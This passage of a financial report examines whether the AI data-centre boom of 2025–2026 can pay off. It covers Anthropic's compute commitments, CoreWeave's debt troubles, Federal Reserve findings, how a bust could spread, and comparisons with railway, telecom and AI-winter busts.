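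Burry thinks much more revenue is needed. He calculates that Anthropic's revenue must grow at least 11.6% a month through 2027, to a run rate of about $377 billion, for the company to meet its commitments. The payment schedule alone does not require that much, but it makes sense to expect more commitments, since Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by Infobae, expects Anthropic to be profitable within a quarter or two and then to start making losses again.

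Customers have committed to pay Anthropic far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Its backlog, the revenue customers have already contracted for, was $13.8 billion in September. That is about two months of revenue at the October rate, so Anthropic can lose most of its customers much faster than it can get out of its contracts with suppliers.

### Gartner's gap and Storm's objection

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimates that the industry needs $8.5 trillion by 2030 and can expect at most $3.6 trillion. If these are totals for the years up to 2030, one can compare them with the payback arithmetic. If the four hyperscalers' capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and stays there, they would need about $3.4 trillion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, slightly less than Gartner's upper limit. This calculation uses the first method above, with five-year chips, and assumes that each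 year's investment starts earning the year after. If capex instead kept growing 70% a year, they would need about $5.1 trillion, and other companies' data centres would add to that.

So a gap as large as Gartner's requires spending to keep rising steeply. If revenue falls short, companies can narrow the gap by building less.

Revenue might also grow faster than Gartner expects. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a run rate of about $130 billion in the autumn of 2026. These two companies alone would take in $3.6 trillion from 2027 to 2030 if their revenue rose about 1.95-fold every year. To take in $8.5 trillion, they would need revenue to rise 2.5-fold a year and reach more than $5 trillion in 2030, over 4% of today's world output. Recent growth is close to that higher rate. Anthropic's growth since July averages 2.4-fold a year, and OpenAI's run rate went from $20 billion to nearly $50 billion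 in nine months. Sustaining such growth for four years is much harder, because revenue would have to rise by about $3 trillion in 2030 alone.

The economist Servaas Storm argues in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that the investment cannot pay off, because scaling has reached rapidly diminishing returns and more chips and data centres will not lead to human-level AI. Scaling laws partly support him, since error falls only slowly as compute grows.

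Customers pay for finished work, and a small drop in error can determine whether code runs or a programmer has to rewrite it. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute bill was less than four times as high. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If returns in dollars had been diminishing as fast as Storm thought, revenue per dollar of compute should have fallen.

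Revenue per dollar of compute did fall in the third quarter, to about $1.60 if the $5 billion of extra computing came on top of a bill as large as the previous quarter's. One quarter with unusually expensive purchases doesn't prove Storm right, but the contracts ahead will test his argument better than the past year did. Anthropic ordered most of the capacity behind its 2026 revenue 12 to 18 months in advance, when it expected less demand. The big deliveries of 2027 and 2028 will arrive even if demand stops growing.

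Revenue forecasts are uncertain even for a single company. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for valuing companies, puts Anthropic's 2036 revenue at $200 billion in his worst case and $1.5 trillion in his best. In the worst case, Anthropic's revenue in 2036 would still be slightly less than the revenue it needs to cover its average payments for 2028 to 2030.

### Do customers get their money's worth?

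Revenue will last only if customers benefit from what they buy. The popular claim that 95% of companies see no return from AI has a weak basis. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT's Project NANDA based on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public AI projects. Of the organisations, 60% had looked into AI tools built for particular business tasks, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had a tool in use that people there credited with a marked and lasting benefit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Of the organisations that ran one, a quarter succeeded. General chatbots were more widely used, with about 40% of organisations adopting them.

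McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a larger survey with less extreme results, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and the question does not measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may be benefiting more. Still, if agents quickly raised profits wherever companies used them, that share should have risen.

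In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The survey counts all firms equally, regardless of size, so this share is a poor guide to how much they spend. Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than the number of firms using AI, which suggests that much of the growth came from existing users spending more. The number of Anthropic's customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 nine months later, according to Cyprus Mail.

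Such large bills are better evidence of value than a survey answer, because companies can cancel most of these purchases quickly. But some of the buyers are AI developers. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to use its own models more. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival labs that trained their models on Claude's answers. Sales to AI developers reflect demand within the AI industry and could shrink with its budgets.

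Customers may also benefit from AI without AI companies earning much from it. OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers, and Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 does a typical task for about 40% less than Opus 5. At that price, customers must buy about 1.67 times as many tasks for Anthropic to earn the same revenue. In a Capgemini study that Cyprus Mail cites, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year because AI was costing more than they had budgeted.

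## Is the investment boom a bubble, and how would it break?

AI can be worth its price to customers and still lose money for the investors who funded the data centres. A *bubble* exists when only unrealistic expectations of future income can justify asset prices or investment. In AI, people use the word for three different problems: overpriced shares, data centres that too few customers will pay to use, and debts that borrowers can't repay or refinance.

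Each can occur without the others. If investors pay $400 billion for a company worth $200 billion, they eventually lose half their money, but the company carries on as before if it has no debts. The owner of a fully rented data centre can go bankrupt if a loan falls due before enough rent has come in to repay it. The US Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating high asset prices and heavy borrowing as separate weaknesses.

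| Problem | What would show it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overpriced shares | Prices that no plausible earnings can justify | Prices are high, but so are earnings forecasts |
| Overbuilt capacity | Idle chips, falling rents, empty buildings | Computing is scarce, with large deliveries due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Fragile debt | Interest above operating profit, trouble refinancing | Clear at some smaller companies, not at the largest |

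Yicai's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, says that large American companies' shares cost more than usual relative to earnings. Over the past year, though, they became cheaper relative to next year's expected earnings, because forecasts rose. The extra return investors can expect from shares over safe bonds is near the bottom of its historical range. El Balad's *بنك إنجلترا يحذر من تقييمات مرتفعة لأسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي وتزايد الديون* (2025), an Arabic news report, says the Bank of England pointed out in December 2025 that prices of AI shares rest partly on earnings expected several years ahead. These shares therefore look expensive relative to past or near-term earnings even if the long-term forecasts turn out to be right.

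There is little evidence of overbuilding so far. Anthropic had to pay extra for computing at short notice, and Dell can't fill its orders for AI servers. But today's shortage doesn't show whether customers will want all the data centres due in 2027 and 2028. Gartner warns that more than $4 trillion of assets could be at risk of write-downs through 2032 if building continues at its current pace.

The evidence of fragile debt is strongest at CoreWeave, the best-known *neocloud*. Neoclouds are a newer kind of company that rents out AI chips and relies heavily on borrowing. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had $846 million of net interest to pay but only $207 million of operating income, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026).

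### Why a bubble is hard to identify in advance

The value of a share depends on future earnings, and small differences in expected growth add up. Suppose a company earns $1 a share, reinvests all of it, and will sell for 15 times its earnings in ten years. If earnings grow at a yearly rate *g*, an investor who wants a return of 10% a year should pay

*price = 15 × (1 + g)^10 / 1.10^10.*

The share is worth $23 at 15% growth and $80 at 30%, so someone who pays $50 has either overpaid badly or found a bargain. Even a few years of 30% growth wouldn't show which, because growth could slow afterwards. The uncertainty is greater for Anthropic, since Damodaran's best case for its 2036 revenue is 7.5 times his worst case.

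Warning signs have also been wrong many times. *AI boom or bust* (Ma, 2026) lists earlier alarms, including each new trillion in Nvidia's market value, the success of a Chinese model from DeepSeek in early 2025 and Michael Burry's bets against AI shares. Share prices reached new records after each one. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist quoted by Ma, therefore sees no reason to treat CoreWeave's troubles as the signal that the boom is ending. Ma adds that investors' habit of buying after every fall could itself be a sign of a bubble.

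How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how often it appears when no bust follows. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a bust within a year is 20%, and that a sell-off in risky bonds comes before 80% of busts but also occurs in 40% of years without one. After a sell-off, the chance of a bust is

*(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33%.*

The sell-off is evidence of a bubble, but continued growth is still twice as likely as a bust. Correctly identifying a bubble is little help in predicting when it will burst, because overpriced shares can become more overpriced for years.

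### Where the money comes from

The largest companies still pay for most of their data centres from their own income, which covered roughly 87% of capex at the four biggest hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects this share to fall sharply. In August it estimated that hyperscalers would invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030, with only a quarter coming from cash flow and new shares, according to the German report *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*.

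Bonds are the simplest way to borrow the rest. By early December 2026, the big cloud companies had issued $279 billion of bonds that year, according to a Reuters analysis cited in *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026). That was more than 2.5 times as much as in 2025. Most of these bonds are *unsecured*, so lenders rely on the company's general ability to pay and have no claim on a particular building or chip.

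*Private credit* is lending by investment funds, outside the banks and the public bond market. KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report, says CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023, $7.5 billion in 2024 and $8.5 billion in March 2026. The investment firm Carlyle thinks private lenders may have to supply about $1 trillion for AI computing, more than half of the assets they now manage. Carlyle sells such investments, but it also advises lenders to cap their exposure before more is built.

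Other arrangements let a small company borrow using a large company's credit. Suppose a developer wants to build a $10 billion data centre but has little money or reputation. If Meta signs a 15-year lease, the developer can show lenders the promised rent and borrow most of the cost, usually through a *special-purpose vehicle*, a separate company that owns only this project. Meta owes no rent until the building opens. Until then, the lease is an *off-balance-sheet commitment*, which is a binding lease, purchase contract or guarantee that a company doesn't record as debt.

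A neocloud can also offer its chips as collateral. Since chips lose value quickly, lenders also want a customer contract and sometimes a guarantee from the chip supplier. If the supplier guarantees a resale price of $6 billion and the lender can sell the chips for only $2 billion after a default, the supplier pays the $4 billion difference.

Secured loans put a company's other lenders at a disadvantage. If the company goes bankrupt, the secured lender has first claim on the chips and the rent from them, and holders of unsecured bonds share what is left. The more a company pledges to new lenders, the less its older bonds may be worth. This helps explain how a company can borrow easily while its existing bonds fall in price.

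### Circular financing in a small example

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker might buy $10 billion of new shares in an AI lab, which then spends all the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. In an ordinary sale, the lab would already have the $10 billion from its own customers.

| Effect on the chip maker | Circular sale | Ordinary sale |
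|---|---|---|
| Reported sales | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit on the chips | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Change in cash | –$3 billion | +$7 billion |
| Shares in the lab | $10 billion | None |

Sales and profit look the same, but in the circular case no outside customer has paid anything. The chip maker has spent $3 billion on manufacturing and received shares that it hopes are worth $10 billion. If the lab fails, the shares become worthless and the $7 billion profit becomes a $3 billion loss.

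The effect on share prices can be larger. If investors value the chip maker at 25 times its yearly profit and expect the sale to repeat every year, an extra $7 billion of profit adds $175 billion to its market value. The sale can repeat only if the lab finds paying customers or the chip maker keeps investing.

But many suppliers finance their customers, as when a car maker lends a driver the money to buy a car. This is ordinary business if the customer can repay from other income. If the lab in the example earns $3 billion a year from its own customers after running costs, it will have earned $15 billion in five years, and the investment was probably sensible. The important questions are whether outside income will eventually replace the supplier's money, whether the supplier discloses the arrangement, and how much of the supplier's sales depends on it.

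Hyperscalers and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion of equity in AI labs and young cloud companies, according to Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. That cumulative total is only about 14% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone, so such investments can't explain most of the boom. They matter much more to the companies that receive them, which Barr says will eventually have to replace the money with revenue from paying customers. Contracts and guarantees add further links between companies. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, has called a significant portion of AI's financial and commercial relationships "self-referencing", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Mint.

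### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve examined the financing of data centres closely for the first time in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, gives its main figures:

- Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023.
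- Such debt made up about 31% of *investment-grade* bonds (those with a low estimated risk of default) issued by non-financial companies in 2026, compared with less than 6% in 2023.
- Public debt for advanced computing came to more than $1.1 trillion, with an unknown amount of private credit on top.
- Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had more than $3 trillion of commitments outside their recorded debt. Over $1 trillion was in leases that had not started, and over $2 trillion in purchase contracts and guarantees.

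The $3 trillion is separate from the roughly $800 billion of debt that the same seven companies should have by the end of the year, as Barr's speech about the report makes clear. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) mistakenly includes debt in the $3 trillion. The Federal Reserve warns that the two figures are "not directly comparable", because companies add up future payments without *discounting* them for the time until they fall due.

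The difference can be large. A 15-year lease at $10 billion a year counts as $150 billion in the undiscounted total. At an interest rate of 6%, the same payments are worth

*$10 billion × (1 – 1.06^(–15)) / 0.06 = $97 billion today.*

Guarantees inflate the total further because each is counted at the most the company could have to pay. A $6 billion guarantee counts in full even if the chips will probably sell for $5 billion. Adding the commitments to the debt would also count some projects twice, once as a developer's bond and again as the lease the bond depends on.

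The commitments are still real obligations. They let strong companies support weak ones, which spreads risk between them. The Federal Reserve, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026), says the largest technology companies may absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system. But their exposure may then be "substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities".

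In a speech on 16 November, quoted in Richter (2026), Barr warned that investors could suffer large losses even if AI transforms the economy, because the returns might come later or be smaller than they expect. Investment would then fall, which would directly lower economic output, and people who had lost money on shares would spend less. Complicated financing could make a sell-off worse, since investors would not know who held the losses.

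Yet Barr also said "I'm less concerned about direct losses", because the boom still relies on a limited amount of debt. He worries more about investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, their lenders demand repayment, so they must sell, which lowers prices further and forces others to sell. According to Yicai, hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the data began in 2013. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centres and related lenders and utilities, though Barr considers their high capital a strong defence. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that he also thought a bust might not happen, because demand might use all the new capacity "and then some".

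The Federal Reserve's survey supports the same conclusion as the speech but is weaker evidence. In September and October, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The survey covered only 23 people, and the risks they named included cyberattacks as well as investment losses.

### The October sell-off

Lenders were still keen to fund data centres in June. Stan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10% the previous November. CoreWeave's own unsecured bonds sold in June at a yield of slightly under 10%.

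In mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2032 fell from about 100 cents per dollar of face value to 75. The lower price raised their *yield*, the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until the borrower repays, to roughly 15%. Max Frumes of the credit-data company 9fin called CoreWeave "absolutely the canary in the coal mine" in CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*, a Reuters report. Larry Holzenthaler, a portfolio manager quoted there, thought the market was overreacting after having been too optimistic.

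The news about revenue had worsened. OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed, the Financial Times published its lower figure for OpenAI's revenue, and Gartner published its forecast of a revenue gap. But Holzenthaler and other investors pointed out that the main risks, such as CoreWeave's heavy debts and dependence on outside money, were already visible in June, so the change was mostly that investors had started to take known risks more seriously.

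The fall spread beyond CoreWeave. Mint reports that bonds for Meta's Hyperion data centre fell just below 92 cents on the dollar and those for Microsoft's Project Excalibur fell below 88. About $18 billion of loans for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico came under stress because power permits were late. A project can therefore run into financial trouble even when customers want its computing.

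A price below face value isn't enough to show that investors expect a default, because all existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* lists an Amazon bond due in 2031 at 95 cents in early December, and few people think Amazon is about to go bankrupt. A better measure is the *spread*, the extra yield over a comparable government bond. The Reuters analysis compared spreads over three months:

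| Borrower | Increase in spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 |
| Data-centre projects | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| CoreWeave | 5.57 |

These figures are almost certainly increases in spreads, although *CoreWeave Anleihen* presents them as whole spreads. CoreWeave's whole spread was about 11 points at the start of December, and *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* describes the figures for Oracle and the four largest companies as increases. If they are increases, investors became much more worried about weak borrowers and hardly more worried about the strongest.

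### What a 60% chance of default means

The most alarming figure was the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt with *credit default swaps*, which pay out if a borrower fails to repay. On 15 October, five-year protection cost as much as 11.9% of the insured debt per year. Bloomberg said this implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026).

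That figure depends on how much lenders would get back. Traders usually assume 40%, so a default costs them 60%. If the yearly price of insurance covers the expected loss, the yearly default rate is 0.119/0.6, or about 20%, and the chance of default within five years is

*1 – e^(–0.20 × 5) = 63%.*

If lenders got back only 20%, the same price would imply about a 53% chance of default. Sellers of the insurance also want a profit for taking the risk, so the chance they actually expect is lower still. Protos found that the odds of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 were 28% on the betting site Polymarket in late November. Such markets can be thinly traded, but the gap shows how uncertain a default probability taken from prices can be.

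Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that CoreWeave was getting stronger and didn't need Nvidia's help. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips. Brian Venturo, a co-founder of CoreWeave, later bought $30 million of its bonds, but ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) notes that he had sold more than $1.2 billion of its shares since 2025.

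### From October to December

Investors were still willing to put enormous sums into AI in November, when Anthropic's stock-market listing raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34% above the sale price. The listing accounts for most of the roughly $105 billion the company has received for new shares since September.

The sale reduces the risk of a bust in one way, because Anthropic can use the money to meet its computing contracts and never has to repay it. But the sale is weak evidence that the shares are worth their price. Investors also rush to buy new shares during bubbles, and buyers who expected a quick gain on the first day didn't need to estimate Anthropic's earnings in 2036.

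CoreWeave's shares fell 48% between 13 October and 20 November. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but it lost $709 million. The company said it would stop selling unsecured bonds at high yields and would rely on customers' advance payments, secured loans and its own cash flow. It expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits within three months.

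In early December, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion at about three percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. The loan is backed by Nvidia chips that serve a Meta contract, and investors offered to lend more than $10 billion, according to World Journal's *需求強 CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, which cites Bloomberg. CoreWeave's unsecured 2032 bonds recovered to 79 cents on the dollar, from less than 72 the week before.

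The recovery was brief. On 4 December the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds came close to 18%, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* points out that lenders financed CoreWeave cheaply when Meta's payments supported the loan, but demanded a very high return when they had to rely on CoreWeave itself. Money for AI data centres was therefore still available in December, but it depended increasingly on the promises of a few large companies.

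### The best case for each side

The best argument against an imminent bust is that the largest buyers don't need lenders to keep spending. In the third quarter, the four largest hyperscalers generated roughly $183 billion in cash from operations, or about $730 billion at a yearly rate, which is as much as they plan to spend on capex in all of 2026. They could keep spending at that level without borrowing, as long as shareholders accepted that little would be left for dividends and share buybacks. Even if all $800 billion of the debt that Barr mentions cost 5.5% a year, interest would be $44 billion, or 6% of the four companies' cash flow, although seven companies owe the debt. On this view, the October sell-off was healthy because lenders turned away from weak borrowers and continued to finance good contracts.

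The best argument on the other side is that the boom has depended on growth, and past levels of cash flow can't pay for it. If the four companies raise capex to $1 trillion in 2027 and their cash flow stays the same, they will need about $270 billion from other sources. They have also promised to support weaker companies, so problems at a neocloud or developer can spread to them. Many of those promises rest on the assumption that a few AI labs will pay far more than they do now. OpenAI's run rate hardly grew between September and November, yet its contract with CoreWeave alone is worth about $22 billion.

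Both sides could be right for different companies. There is strong evidence that neoclouds' debt is fragile and that the largest companies can survive large losses. The main disagreement is about the capacity due in 2027 and 2028. If customers pay for it, today's share prices and loans may turn out to be reasonable. If they don't, strong companies will still be able to build but will have much less reason to.

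### How a bust would spread

A bust would probably begin with disappointing revenue at one or more AI labs, and OpenAI's results already suggest this could happen. The problem needn't spread while computing is scarce, because other customers will rent the capacity one lab gives up. Labs with plenty of cash can also keep paying for a while. The problem becomes serious if several large customers want less capacity at the same time, just as new data centres open.

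Lenders would then ask for higher returns or refuse to lend. A company doesn't pay more interest on its existing bonds when their price falls, so it can wait out a bad market if it needs no new money. CoreWeave can't wait long. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings, but its operations generated only $5.6 billion in cash, so it had to find the other $18 billion elsewhere. Borrowing that much at 16% rather than 9.75% would cost an extra $1.1 billion a year, which is more than CoreWeave would make in operating income over a year at its third-quarter rate.

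Moody's, a credit-rating agency, has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Some borrowers have already shelved planned bond sales. Borrowers can still raise money through loans backed by a strong customer, as CoreWeave did in December, or from customers who pay in advance. If a neocloud fails anyway, a stronger company can buy its data centres. Gartner expects 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, which would mean heavy losses for many of their lenders, but the chips would keep running.

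Companies that can't borrow cancel or delay orders. CoreWeave spends about $31 billion a year, 4% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan for 2026, so its failure alone would hardly affect total demand, and hyperscalers might take its place in the queue for chips. Demand depends mainly on whether the hyperscalers cut their own orders. Their profits allow them to keep ordering, and leases and purchase contracts oblige them to pay for some capacity whether they use it or not. But they may cut back if new data centres stand idle or shareholders demand cash.

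Suppliers would be hit next. If the four or five customers that bring in about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept their orders steady and all the others halved theirs, that revenue would fall by about a quarter. It would fall much further if the largest customers also cut their orders. Suppliers could also lose money on their shares in labs and neoclouds, and have to pay out on resale guarantees, because chips would be losing value just when borrowers were failing. Long order books and high profit margins would limit the damage.

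Suppliers with falling income would have less to invest in AI labs, and other investors would probably be more cautious. OpenAI would be the most exposed of the large labs because it has heavy losses and no stock-market listing. Anthropic's cash would give it much more time, while Google and Meta can fund their AI research from advertising revenue. A lab that runs short of money buys less computing, which lowers data-centre owners' revenue and starts the process again.

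How far this would go depends on how strongly each round of cuts causes another. Suppose companies first cancel $100 billion of orders, and every dollar of cancellations eventually leads to a further *m* dollars. If *m* is below 1, the total is

*$100 billion / (1 – m).*

With *m* = 0.2 the total is $125 billion, and with *m* = 0.7 it is $333 billion. Nobody has measured *m* for the AI industry. Borrowing, guarantees and circular investments raise it. The hyperscalers' income from advertising, software and online shopping lowers it, because most of that money doesn't come from AI labs.

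That protection could weaken in a broader crash. If falling AI shares forced indebted investors to sell other assets and made households spend less, as Barr fears, the hyperscalers' advertising and retail income would also fall. They would then have less money when the rest of the industry needed them most.

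## What happened to technology when earlier booms ended?

Investors have overbuilt new technologies and lost their money before, and AI research has twice lost much of its funding. The table compares these episodes by the size of the boom, how far investment fell, what became of the assets and whether the technology kept improving.

| Boom | Peak | Fall | Later use of the assets | Technical progress |
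|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | 1,182 miles opened in 1848 | 77% by 1851 | Traffic kept growing | Continued |
| American railways, 1870s | About 7,400 miles built in 1871 | 77% by 1875 | Heavy, and building later passed the old peak | Steel rails replaced iron |
| American telecoms, 1990s | $121 billion invested in 2000 | About half by 2003 | Fibre filled up over many years | Continued, with less research at some suppliers |
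| AI research, 1970s | No reliable total | Severe in Britain, partial in the United States | Few lasting assets | Slower in some areas |
| Lisp machines, 1980s | About $500 million industry | Almost total | Almost none | Moved to other methods |

### Britain's railway mania

In the 1840s, promoters told British investors that new railway lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. Odlyzko (2012) finds in *The Railway Mania* that the lines cost £30,000–40,000 a mile and that most brought in £1,000–1,500. Each £100 invested in those lines therefore brought in £2.50–5 a year before running costs, compared with the £10 investors expected. Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

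Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology manias, blames bad forecasts more than fraud. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), he argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing demand would be too low.

Odlyzko estimates that the boom, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4–5 trillion in the modern United States over about five years. If he assumed annual GDP of $15–20 trillion, as in the 2010s, that is 4–7% of GDP a year.

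Customers kept using the railways while shareholders lost their money. Multiplying Odlyzko's figures for miles in service by revenue per mile shows that total revenue rose from £7.3 million in 1844 to £15.3 million in 1851, with only a small dip in 1849. The network tripled over the same period, so revenue per mile fell.

Railway investment had nearly stopped by the early 1850s. It came back in the 1860s, when another mania added about as much track as the first, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022). Engineers kept improving the technology between the manias, and laid the first steel rails in 1857.

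### The American bust of 1873

The American railway bust began partly because lenders were scarce. European investors had long financed American railways, but the 1870 war between France and Prussia disrupted capital markets there for two years. Fortune (2026) adds that political scandals had damaged the railways' reputation, and that the Rothschilds, Europe's leading bankers, would underwrite only bonds guaranteed by the US government. Railway companies soon had more bonds to sell than investors wanted. Many of the companies went bankrupt, and a major bank also failed (EconoFact).

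New railroad construction in the US fell from about 7,400 miles in 1871 to 1,700 in 1875. It didn't pass the 1871 peak until 1881, so the bust delayed the expansion of the network by roughly ten years.

Rails kept getting better during the depression of the 1870s. Andrew Carnegie opened a large steelworks near Pittsburgh in 1875, and steel rails lasted much longer than iron ones. Railway companies had to replace worn rails even when they built no new lines, so steelmakers still had customers. AI companies would also need some new chips even if they stopped expanding, because old ones wear out or become too expensive to run.

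### Telecoms and dot-coms

Telecom companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks in the late 1990s, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Executives at WorldCom, one of the biggest builders, claimed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold in three years. It actually doubled about once a year, which is about eightfold growth over the same period.

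In 2002 only about 2.7% of the fibre was in use. The waste was smaller than that figure suggests, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra fibres in it. Technical progress also caused some of the glut, since new equipment could send many colours of light through one fibre and companies needed fewer fibres for the same traffic.

WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and the Nasdaq share index lost almost 80% of its value. Investors who later bought bankrupt networks very cheaply earned good returns. Internet traffic eventually filled the fibre, and cheap bandwidth helped video services such as YouTube, which started in 2005.

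Equipment makers suffered more lasting damage. Lucent, which owned the research laboratory Bell Labs, lost most of its orders and cut its research staff. But computer chips kept improving. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, yet the number of transistors in Intel's Pentium 4 rose from 42 million in late 2000 to 125 million in early 2004, doubling about every 25 months, close to the usual pace of Moore's law. One bad year did not visibly slow chip development, but sales had recovered by 2004, and a longer slump might have done more harm.

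### The two AI winters

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The effect of funding cuts on progress is hard to work out because funders usually make them after disappointing results.

The first AI winter began in 1966, when an American report that was very sceptical of machine translation led the US government to reduce its support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that the field had not had the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI at most universities there.

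One of Lighthill's criticisms was that programs that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because there were too many possibilities to check. If a program has 30 options at every step of a plan, looking ten steps ahead means checking 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences. A computer 1,000 times as fast could look only about two steps further in the same time, so more money for the same methods would have achieved little.

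The cuts at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had more than one cause. A 1969 law required military research to have a direct military purpose, which made open-ended AI projects harder to fund however well they were going. DARPA was also disappointed with specific results and cancelled a $3 million annual grant for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University.

Some work continued. IBM paid for its own research on speech recognition, and researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to diagnose infections. MYCIN was an early *expert system*, a program that applies rules based on specialists' knowledge. Expert systems became the basis of the next boom.

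In the 1980s companies bought expert systems and *Lisp machines*, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Manufacturers had sold perhaps 7,000 of these machines by 1988, but the market had collapsed in 1987. It collapsed because customers switched to cheaper general-purpose computers, which had become good enough to run the same programs and were a better product, and not because of a lack of money.

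Expert systems were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes in situations their developers had not foreseen. DARPA cut AI funding again in the late 1980s, though its wider computing programme lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion in total.

Meanwhile, researchers made some of the most important advances in neural networks. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised backpropagation, the procedure still used to train them. A Bell Labs team used a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and the LSTM appeared in 1997. The cuts mostly hit rule-based AI, which had received most of the money, and did less damage to neural networks, the approach that later succeeded.

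Technical disappointment therefore explains most of the second AI winter and a good part of the first. The funding cuts themselves did the clearest damage in Britain, where one report led to the end of good projects along with bad ones, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983.

Computers kept improving through both AI winters because banks, offices and households paid for them. If chip density doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in a decade, and neural networks needed the extra computing power to become useful. Today chip and memory makers depend heavily on AI companies, so a new AI winter could slow hardware progress too.

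### How big is the present boom?

In the most widely quoted comparison, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railways from 1870 to 1890, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*.

These figures have changed since March, when *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gave 2.8% for AI and 2.4% for railways from 1865 to 1890. Van Nieuwerburgh assumed 200 gigawatts of new data centres at $41 billion per gigawatt, or $8.2 trillion in total. By September, the total had risen to $10.3 trillion even though the new capacity had fallen to 183 gigawatts, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. If the total covers only that capacity, each gigawatt now costs about $56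 billion.

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, banks and rating agencies get lower figures because they add up the spending companies have announced, while Van Nieuwerburgh starts from planned construction and assumes it will cost more than the companies expect. His average also runs to 2032, so he assumes the boom will not end in a bust before then.

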